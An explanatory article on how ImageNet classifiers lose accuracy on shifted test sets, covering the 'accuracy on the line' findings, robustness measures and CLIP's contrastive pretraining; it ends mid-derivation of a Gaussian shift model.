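# How web-scale pretraining broke the robustness trends of ImageNet classifiers

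## What does it mean to test an image classifier on shifted data?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a list, such as "tortoise" or "teapot". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs agree with the labels on a large set of example pictures. A distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind it is tested on.

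Much of what researchers know about such shifts comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. For years, those classifiers lost accuracy on newly gathered pictures in a very regular pattern, and hardly any technique changed it. OpenAI's CLIP models, published in early 2021 and trained on pictures and captions from the web, did not fit this pattern.

### ImageNet and its own test set

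*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet was built. Its builders took concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and entered them into image search engines, using several languages to get more pictures. They then paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each picture contained the object. By August 2014 they had about 14.2 million images under 21,841 concepts. Research on classifiers mostly uses a fixed subset from a yearly competition that began in 2010. It has 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Unless otherwise specified, "ImageNet" means this subset.

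The organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test images secret. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) points out that most papers developed and tested their models on the 50,000 validation images instead. As a result, "the ImageNet test set" usually means the validation images.

The basic score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is the right label. The ImageNet competition popularized a more lenient score, top-5 accuracy, which *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) defines as the share of images whose true label is among the classifier's five most confident outputs. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026), and some people began to call the classifiers superhuman.

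What such a score warrants is narrower than that. A distribution assigns to each possible labelled picture the probability that a given way of gathering data will produce it. Write $D$ for ImageNet's distribution and $f$ for a classifier. The quantity of interest is

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x)=y\,],$$

the probability that the classifier's answer $f(x)$ equals the true label $y$ for a picture $x$ drawn from $D$. Nobody can compute this exactly. Researchers instead draw a test set from $D$, keep it out of training, and take the share of correct answers as an estimate. It is a good estimate: Recht and colleagues note that with 10,000 pictures the 95% confidence interval reaches at most one percentage point either way. But it is an estimate for $D$ and for nothing else.

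Accidental regularities in $D$ can hide a classifier's flaws. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of sea turtles, which people tend to photograph in the sea, and tortoises, which they tend to photograph on land. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 95% of the sea turtle pictures show the sea and 95% of the tortoise pictures show land. A classifier that uses only the background would score 95% on any test set drawn the same way, and a larger test set would not expose the flaw. On pictures with sea or land backgrounds chosen at random, it would score 50%.

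Studies in this literature therefore report two kinds of accuracy. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on a test set deliberately collected or altered to differ from the ID data. In practice, ID accuracy nearly always means accuracy on the ImageNet test set. Researchers use the term even for models such as CLIP that were not trained on ImageNet's training set, although the ImageNet test set is not strictly in-distribution for them.

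*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) divides shifts into natural and synthetic. A natural shift uses unmodified images collected in a different way from the original test set. A synthetic shift alters existing images to test robustness, for example by adding noise or blur. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and exactly defined, since anyone can apply the same blur to any picture. Changes in lighting or scene composition can't be defined this exactly, but classifiers in everyday use have to cope with them. For their natural shifts, Taori and colleagues chose test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. An ideal classifier should therefore lose little or no accuracy between the original test set and the shifted one. If the labels were careless, a drop might reflect labelling errors rather than the model.

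### The shifted test sets

ImageNetV2, the mildest natural shift, was intended to have no shift at all. Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photos uploaded to Flickr during a similar period, gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions, and ended with 10,000 new images across the 1,000 classes. They found the original distribution "astonishingly hard" to replicate, and small choices in the cleaning step changed accuracy considerably.

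Two other test sets use drawings and other renditions instead of photos. Wang and colleagues made ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images for "sketch of" each class name, limiting the results to black and white, and deleting irrelevant images. It has 50,000 images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. When a class had too few images left, the team added flipped and rotated copies. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 renditions of 200 classes for ImageNet-R, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect "photos only", so the training set has few such images. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so results on the two are not fully independent.

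Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to address the background problem. Workers photographed objects in their own homes, with the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint all set at random. The dataset has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. It has no training set, and its terms of use forbid tuning a model on the images. Taori and colleagues mention a criticism of some of the labels, but report that a substantial drop in accuracy remains after correcting for it.

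Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from photographs that an existing classifier got wrong. They downloaded pictures of 200 classes from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and elsewhere, and discarded every picture that a ResNet-50, a widely used network design from 2015, classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 survived this filter; a second filter against repetitive errors left 1,452, and the team picked 80 of those by hand. The finished set has 7,500 unmodified photographs, on which the team estimated human accuracy at about 90%. On a common measure of distance between image collections, ImageNet's validation and test sets are about 1 apart, and ImageNet-A is about 50 from either. However, the team selected the pictures using one network's errors, and a later design may not misclassify the same ones.

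The two video sets test consistency across similar frames. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one "anchor" frame from each of 3,139 videos, and up to ten frames before it and ten after. Four annotators removed neighbouring frames that looked different from the anchor or had a wrong label. ImageNet-Vid-Robust contains 1,109 anchors from one video collection and their neighbours, and YTBB-Robust contains 2,030 from another. Each set gives two scores. The first is ordinary accuracy on the anchors. The second uses the worst frame near each anchor, so the whole video counts as wrong if the classifier misclassifies even one of about twenty nearly identical frames.

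ImageNet-C is the usual test for synthetic shifts. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applying 15 computer-generated corruptions to ImageNet's validation images. These include several kinds of noise and blur, as well as snow, fog, pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption is applied at five strengths, so every image has 75 altered versions.

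Several of these sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes, and telling 200 classes apart is easier than telling 1,000 apart. Taori and colleagues therefore compute the matching ID accuracy on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The video sets need a further adjustment because their classes are coarser than ImageNet's. For example, ImageNet has no "person" class, so baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver all count as correct answers for that class in YTBB-Robust.

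Averages over several test sets also need some care, because papers may not average over the same sets. CLIP was introduced in Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which reports on seven natural shifts. Taori and colleagues also report on seven, but not the same seven. They count each video set twice, once for each way of scoring, and cover ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch in an appendix. Radford and colleagues count each video set once and include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch in their seven.

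### Two ways to train a classifier

In standard supervised training, every picture has one label from a fixed list of classes. The network turns the picture into a list of numbers, called its feature vector, and the last layer uses that vector to compute one score per class. Training raises the score of the right class relative to the others. The list of classes is therefore part of the network. A network trained on ImageNet has 1,000 outputs, and making it recognise something else requires finding labelled examples and training again.

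Radford and colleagues dropped the fixed list. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from public web sources by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, keeping at most 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase. CLIP consists of two networks trained together on these pairs. An image encoder turns an image into a vector, a text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length, and training makes the vectors of a matching pair similar.

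Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs. Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of text $j$, both rescaled to length 1. Their product $u_i\cdot v_j$ is then the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The procedure computes all $N\times N$ similarities and gives image $i$ the loss

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_j)},$$

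where $s$ is a scale factor that the model also learns. The loss is small when the image's own text is much more similar to it than every other text in the batch. A mirror-image loss does the same for each text against all the images, and training lowers the average of the two. With CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs, every picture competes with one right text and 32,767 wrong ones. This setting of right pairs against wrong ones gives the method its name, contrastive training.

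Radford and colleagues chose to train by matching images with captions because it was more efficient. They had first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, and it learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occurred, not their order. Replacing the simpler model's task with matching improved efficiency by about another factor of four. "CLIP" has since become a name for the training method as well as for OpenAI's own models, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) explicitly uses it in this broader sense.

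### Classifying with and without labelled examples

A model that can match pictures with texts can also classify, without any labelled examples of the task. This is zero-shot classification. Take a photograph of a tortoise on a beach and three candidate classes: tortoise, sea turtle and teapot. The first step puts each name into a sentence, "A photo of a tortoise." and so on, and the text encoder turns the three sentences into three vectors. The image encoder turns the photograph into a fourth. Next come the cosine similarities between the photograph's vector and each of the three text vectors. The last step multiplies these by the scale factor, which CLIP's training caps at 100, and converts the results into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. With invented similarities and a factor of 100, the numbers look like this:

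| Class name | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tortoise | 0.27 | 27 | 95.3% |
| sea turtle | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| teapot | 0.15 | 15 | under 0.001% |

The answer is "tortoise". A gap of only 0.03 in similarity has become odds of twenty to one.

For ImageNet the procedure is the same with 1,000 names. CLIP computes the text vectors once, from the class names, and uses them in place of the last layer that a supervised network learns from labelled pictures. Because the vectors come from text, the wording affects accuracy. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called "crane", for example, and the word alone does not distinguish them. Radford and colleagues found that the sentence "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare class name, and that averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5. Their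 best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, level with the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training examples. "Zero-shot" refers only to those labelled examples, and CLIP's 400 million web images may still have included pictures of the same classes.

Two other ways of applying a pretrained model need labelled examples. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's features while the model itself stays unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model's own weights further on data for a particular task. It usually gives higher accuracy, but Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for judging what a model had learned in pretraining, because fine-tuning can hide defects in the features by making up for them.

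Every model, however it classifies, has an accuracy on ImageNet and an accuracy on each shifted set. For most of a decade, teams competed on ImageNet accuracy, tuning their models against the same 50,000 pictures. Recht and colleagues pointed out that later models might owe their higher scores to a better fit to those particular pictures. In that case, accuracy on fresh data would have levelled off, or even fallen, while the published numbers kept rising. So researchers needed to know whether a model that improves on ImageNet also improves on other data, and by how much.

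## How closely did shifted accuracy follow ImageNet accuracy?

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to find out whether years of tuning on the same 50,000 pictures had inflated ImageNet scores. Write $S$ for the original test set and $S'$ for the new one, and $D$ and $D'$ for the distributions behind them. For any model, the drop in accuracy is then a sum of three parts:

$$\mathrm{acc}_S-\mathrm{acc}_{S'}=(\mathrm{acc}_S-\mathrm{acc}_D)+(\mathrm{acc}_D-\mathrm{acc}_{D'})+(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}-\mathrm{acc}_{S'}).$$

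The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on $S$ raised the model's score above its true accuracy. The second is the distribution gap, which comes from any difference in how the old and new pictures were gathered. The third is sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 pictures.

For a single model, nobody can separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, because the model's accuracy on $D$ is unknown. A large group of models provides more evidence, because if tuning had inflated the scores, later models should lose more accuracy than earlier ones on the new images.

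### Matching the new pictures to the old

The comparison is cleanest when the distribution gap is small, so the team put most of its effort into keeping it small. It collected 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, all from the year or two after ImageNet's 2012 release. It took the search results in order of upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might depend on models trained on ImageNet.

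Mechanical Turk workers then looked at grids of 48 pictures and ticked every picture that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is called its selection frequency. The team mixed original validation pictures into the grids so that the same workers judged old and new pictures.

For each class, the team sorted the old pictures into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new pictures in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. The new pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old ones.

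Before running any model on the set, the team also checked every picture by eye and replaced wrong images and near-duplicates over 33 rounds. This review raised a ResNet's accuracy by about four points, so it can't have caused the drop that followed.

### A large drop and an unchanged ranking

All 67 models scored lower on the new pictures, most of them by 10 to 13 points. The models included AlexNet, the 2012 network that made neural networks the standard approach to ImageNet, and Fisher vectors, an older method without a deep network.

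| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 to 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 to 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 to 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 to 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 to 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 to 65 |

In top-5 accuracy the best model fell from 96% to 90%. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had reached 89% on the old pictures, so the drop undid roughly five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the neural networks well:

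$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2\%,$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope. By this formula, a model at 60% on ImageNet should get 46.4% on the new set, and a model at 80% should get 68.6%. The better model loses about two points less. Heavy overfitting to the old pictures would have produced the opposite. Recht and colleagues found the same thing, with a steeper slope of 1.69, when they rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes that researchers had tuned on for just as long.

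Another check gave evidence against overfitting. Recht and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 five more times, each time holding out a different 50,000 of the training pictures and training on the usual validation pictures instead. Its top-5 accuracy on the held-out pictures was 92.6% every time, against 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. The held-out pictures were no harder than the validation set, even though nobody had used them as a test set to tune models. They point out that these tests would still miss overfitting if tuning lowered every model's accuracy on new data by the same number of points, since that would change neither the ranking nor the slope.

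That left the distribution gap as the likely cause. To show how sensitive the models were to it, the team built two more test sets from the same candidate pool, one drawn from pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 and one from the most often selected pictures in each class.

| Version of the new test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
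| Matched to ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The pictures in all three sets come from Flickr, and the team checked the labels in each. Yet the average score varies by 14 points across the sets, about the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks after AlexNet. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the builders of a test set cleaned it. The relation between models was much steadier, and in each version the new accuracies closely followed a line when plotted against ImageNet accuracy.

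### Was ImageNetV2 harder by accident?

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matching step has a statistical flaw. A selection frequency from ten workers is a noisy estimate of how often workers in general would select the image. The paper's analogy uses two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If every coin is tossed ten times, the fair coins that show ten heads have the same results as the coins in the first pile, but only about half of them will land heads on the next toss.

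The old ImageNet pictures had already been filtered for quality, unlike the Flickr candidates. If eight of ten workers ticked a picture from each group, the Flickr picture is therefore more likely to be a mediocre one whose count was high by chance. Matching the counts leaves the new pictures worse, on average, than the old ones.

Engstrom and colleagues worked this out for a simple case. Suppose the true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ among the candidates, and $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ in ImageNet. With $n$ workers per picture, the matched set is then a mixture:

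$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;\text{ImageNet-like}\;+\;\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;\text{unfiltered Flickr}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29% of the mixture is unfiltered Flickr. More workers shrink that share, but no finite number removes it.

To measure the effect on the real data, Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture. The old pictures now had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures are higher than in the original study, probably because the team screened its workers. The new pictures, which had seemed slightly easier for people to recognise in the original study, turned out to be clearly harder. The original study's raw data pointed the same way. When the team repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected with more noise.

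Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how large the drop would have been with properly matched pictures. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new selection frequencies cut it from 11.7 points to 5.7. This correction is still too small, because frequencies estimated from 40 workers are also noisy. Recalculating the result with one worker left out at a time, a standard way to remove the bias this noise causes, brought the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies brought it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. Engstrom and colleagues put forward this last figure, which depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

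The correction also lowers the slope from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the bias may have produced the finding that better models lose less on new pictures. The case against overfitting is weaker but still holds, since a slope of 1 means that each point gained on ImageNet brought a full point on new pictures. The remaining 3.6 points could come from a real difference between the distributions, some overfitting, or bias that the correction leaves out, such as some workers being stricter than others.

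This dispute matters less for the study of robustness than it may seem. A test set whose objects are harder to recognise is shifted, even if its builders did not intend the shift. The accuracies also fall on a line both before and after the correction.

### Why the line needs stretched axes

A straight line in plain percentages can't hold at every accuracy level. The formula above would give a model with 15% accuracy on ImageNet a negative accuracy on the new set. It already underestimates the Fisher vectors in the table, predicting 18.8% when they got 24.1%.

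The usual remedy is to stretch both axes so that the range from 0 to 1 covers the whole number line. The logit of an accuracy $p$ is the logarithm of its odds,

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. The probit, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, does nearly the same job with the bell curve: it is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share $p$ of the probability below it. On either scale, going from 98% to 99% counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%. Recht and colleagues found that on the probit scale one line described all their models, from 21% to 83% on ImageNet, including the Fisher vectors.

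### Effective and relative robustness

When ImageNet accuracy nearly determines accuracy on a shifted test set, a high score on the shifted set is weak evidence of robustness, because the model may just be a better ImageNet classifier. The drop from ImageNet accuracy to shifted accuracy is no better as a measure, since it also changes along the trend line. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed comparing each model's shifted accuracy with the value the line predicts from its ImageNet accuracy.

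Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that goes with a given standard accuracy. To find it, Taori and colleagues fitted a straight line on the logit scale, using only standard models, meaning models trained on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet data without any technique aimed at robustness. The effective robustness of a model is its distance above or below this baseline:

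$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

A typical standard model has an effective robustness near zero, however accurate it is.

The second measure concerns a technique rather than a finished model. If $f'$ is the model that results from applying the technique to $f$, the relative robustness is

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

An invented example shows why both are needed. Suppose the baseline for some shift is $\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=0.9\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1)-0.5$. For a model at 76% on ImageNet, the logit is 1.153. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.537, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63.1%. If the model actually gets 70% on the shifted set, its effective robustness is about +6.9 points. Now suppose that two techniques, starting from the same ordinary model, produce models B and C:

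| Invented model | ImageNet | Baseline expects | Shifted set | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary model | 80% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 0 | – |
| B, first technique | 76% | 63.1% | 70.0% | +6.9 | +2.1 |
| C, second technique | 60% | 46.6% | 52.0% | +5.4 | −15.9 |

B and C both lie well above the line. But A is better than C for classifying the shifted pictures, because the second technique lowered accuracy on both sets, though by less on the shifted one. A useful technique needs positive values on both measures.

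### Two hundred models, many shifts

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions. Most of the conditions are synthetic, such as one kind of blur at one strength. The researchers count 78 standard models, 86 with some technique for robustness and 30 trained on much more data. These groups add up to 194, ten short of the stated total. The robustness techniques include changes to the network's design, training on altered copies of the pictures, and adversarial training, in which the model learns from pictures with tiny changes computed to mislead it.

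The $r^2$ of each fit is the share of the variation in (rescaled) shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. For the standard models, it was 1.00 on ImageNetV2 after rounding, and 0.95 on both ObjectNet and the single frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. It was only 0.83 on the single frames of YTBB-Robust, the other video set. Taori and colleagues attribute this mainly to its classes, which don't match ImageNet's well. The ObjectNet result is more surprising than the ImageNetV2 one, because ObjectNet's builders chose unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

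Most robustness techniques also left models on the line. One adversarially trained ResNet-50, for example, scored only 62.4% on ImageNet, and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was half a percentage point. The main exceptions on photographs were some models trained on far more data, and their gains were small.

Many of these techniques did work on the synthetic shifts researchers had developed them for. To test whether that success carried over to new photographs, Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on synthetic shifts with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 among the models outside the standard group. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. A model's resistance to corruptions or attacks therefore barely predicted its robustness on new photographs.

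Some corruptions tracked robustness on ImageNetV2 more closely than others, which an average can hide. Robustness to changes in brightness had a correlation of up to 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered brightness still ended up 0.3 points below the line.

The result is less uniform outside ordinary photographs. On the worst-frame scores for video, where one misclassified frame counts against the whole clip, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ from each other by small changes, much as attacked pictures differ from the originals. But most of these models were like model C in the invented example. Among the ResNet-50 versions, the average relative robustness was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7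 on YTBB-Robust.

The claim that hardly any technique moved models off the line is well supported for new photographs of the same classes, but too strong for drawings and other renditions. The clearest counterexamples come from ImageNet-R, a collection of renditions such as paintings, cartoons and toys. An adversarially trained network with added denoising layers reached an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, which both train on heavily distorted copies of the pictures, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

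ImageNet-A broke the pattern in a different way. Its builders kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and the plot of accuracies bends sharply at the ResNet-50's position. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the rate for guessing among 200 classes. Above the bend, each further point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues had to fit a separate line to each side. The filter causes the bend, which would presumably have appeared elsewhere if the builders had used another network. A single straight trend should therefore be expected only when nobody has chosen the test pictures based on the errors of the models being tested.

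### The same pattern beyond ImageNet

These results came from one training set and mostly from models that other people had already trained and published. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained their own models and tested whether the pattern held for other kinds of pictures. Their experiments involved more than 3,000 models. For each pair of a training distribution and a shifted one, they trained many different models on the first, tested them on both, and plotted the two accuracies on the probit scale.

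| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from ImageNet pictures | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | the CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | the CIFAR-10 test pictures with changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
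| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-rendered objects | same objects, other lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife cameras | cameras at other locations | 0.881 / 0.536 | 66 / 63 |

Most values are above 0.97, but those for the wildlife data are lower. On that data, models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line (0.881), and models trained from scratch followed a different line much more loosely (0.536).

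The satellite result matters because it comes from a practical task and because its shifted accuracy is measured in the region where the model does worst. Even in that region, accuracy rose consistently with accuracy on the old images.

Miller and colleagues also varied one thing at a time, mainly on CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set. They changed model size, the strength of regularization (penalties that keep a model simple) and the training algorithm. They also tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained models on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the pictures. Each of these changes moved models far up or down the line but not off it, and each gave an $R^2$ of 0.99. Methods that have little in common with neural networks, such as nearest neighbours (which gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures), fell on the same line. The same experiments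 on four other shifts, including the satellite images, gave the same result.

A model trained on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 is less accurate than one trained on all of it, and its accuracy on the shifted set is lower by just the amount the trend line predicts. More data of the same kind therefore improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

### Where the line breaks down

In the study, the link between accuracy on familiar and shifted data failed most clearly on Camelyon17, a medical dataset. The task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital not represented in the training data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level for two possible answers, to 95% on the new one.

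The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs, so luck in a single training run doesn't explain it. Training on strongly altered copies of the pictures narrowed the spread without removing it. A possible cause is that many patches come from the same slide or hospital and look alike, so the dataset has fewer distinct examples than its size suggests. In a CIFAR-10 experiment that imitated this, near-copies in the test set made shifted accuracy considerably more erratic.

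The linear trend also broke down under some synthetic shifts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under fog closely followed a line, but plain random noise gave one of the worst fits, even though it is much easier to describe mathematically. Accuracy under corruptions followed the trend more closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues could not explain why. How natural or severe a shift looks is evidently a poor guide to whether the trend will hold.

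### What Miller and colleagues conjectured

Miller and colleagues turned the pattern into a precise claim, their Conjecture 1, about particular shifts such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. It holds that there are two fixed numbers, a slope $a$ and an offset $b$, such that

$$\bigl|\,\Phi\bigl(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(f))+b\bigr)-\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)\,\bigr|\le 0.01$$

for every model $f$ trained by empirical risk minimization on the training distribution $D$. Empirical risk minimization is the ordinary way of training, in which the procedure lowers the average error on the training examples. In words: take a model trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, look up its ImageNet accuracy, and the curve gives its ImageNetV2 accuracy to within one point. If that is true, choosing a model for the shifted pictures requires no shifted pictures at all. The one with the best ImageNet score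 will do, give or take a point.

A one-point margin is narrow, about the size of the sampling error on 10,000 images, so a single model just outside it would be weak evidence of a departure from the trend. BN-Inception, a standard network in Taori and colleagues' collection, lies 1.0 points above their line.

The condition on training is essential. Without it, anyone could break the claim with a trick that Miller and colleagues describe, which is to answer some of the pictures with a good model and guess the rest. Model A from the invented example scores 80% on ImageNet and 67.9% on the shifted set. If a coin toss decides for each picture whether to use A or guess among 1,000 classes, the accuracies fall to about 40% and 34%. The baseline for a model at 40% is only 29.7%, so the mixture has an effective robustness of +4.3 points, although it is worse than A on both sets. Apart from such tricks,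 Miller and colleagues knew of no model trained only on the original data that departed from the line by much on these shifts. They considered a stronger conjecture about every "useful" model of that kind, but found no satisfactory way to define "useful".

The condition also excludes models that learned from other data, so CLIP's results on ImageNetV2 can't refute the conjecture, however far from the line they fall. Miller and colleagues worded it this way because they already knew that pretraining on other data sometimes, but not always, moved models off the line. Recht and colleagues and Taori and colleagues published before CLIP, but Miller and colleagues published after it and included two CLIP models in their experiments.

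## Why would such different models fall on one line?

A nearest-neighbour classifier and a deep network work in very different ways, yet Miller and colleagues found both on the same line for CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set. Nobody has fully explained why, but there are two partial explanations, one based on the geometry of the shift and one on how similar the models' errors are. Both depend on conditions that don't always hold, and later studies have found datasets where the line bends or slopes downwards.

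### What the older theory allows

Classical theory relates the two accuracies by bounds of the form

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f)-\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)|\le d(D,D'),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. One choice for $d$ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ give to any one event. "The classifier is right" is such an event, so its probability can't change by more than $d$.

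The bound holds for every model, so $d$ must be at least as large as the biggest drop. AlexNet lost 12.5 points on ImageNetV2, so $d$ is at least 0.125, leaving sampling error aside. The bound then allows a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet to score anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5% on ImageNetV2. The fitted line gives 68.6% for such a model, and real models stay close to the line.

A smaller $d$ narrows the band, but the band always surrounds the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal. Miller and colleagues point out that such a bound can make OOD accuracy predictable only by making it nearly equal to ID accuracy. The bound allows a tight line well below the diagonal but does not predict one.

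### A shift in a random direction

To get a line from theory, Miller and colleagues analysed a much simpler problem than classifying photographs. There are two equally common classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers (from here on, $d$ is this number of dimensions). In the original distribution, the examples form two round clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the noise:

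$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma.$$

Here $\alpha$ rescales the original difference between the classes, $\gamma$ rescales the noise, and $\Delta$ is a random unit vector. $\beta$ sets how far the centres move along $\Delta$.

A linear classifier has a list of weights $\theta$ and answers with the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. It is right when $y\,\theta\cdot x$ is positive. That quantity is normally distributed with mean $\theta\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\|\theta\|\sigma$, so

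$$\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\|\theta\|\sigma}\right).$$

The probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ undoes $\Phi$ and leaves the fraction inside the brackets. Repeating the calculation with $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ gives
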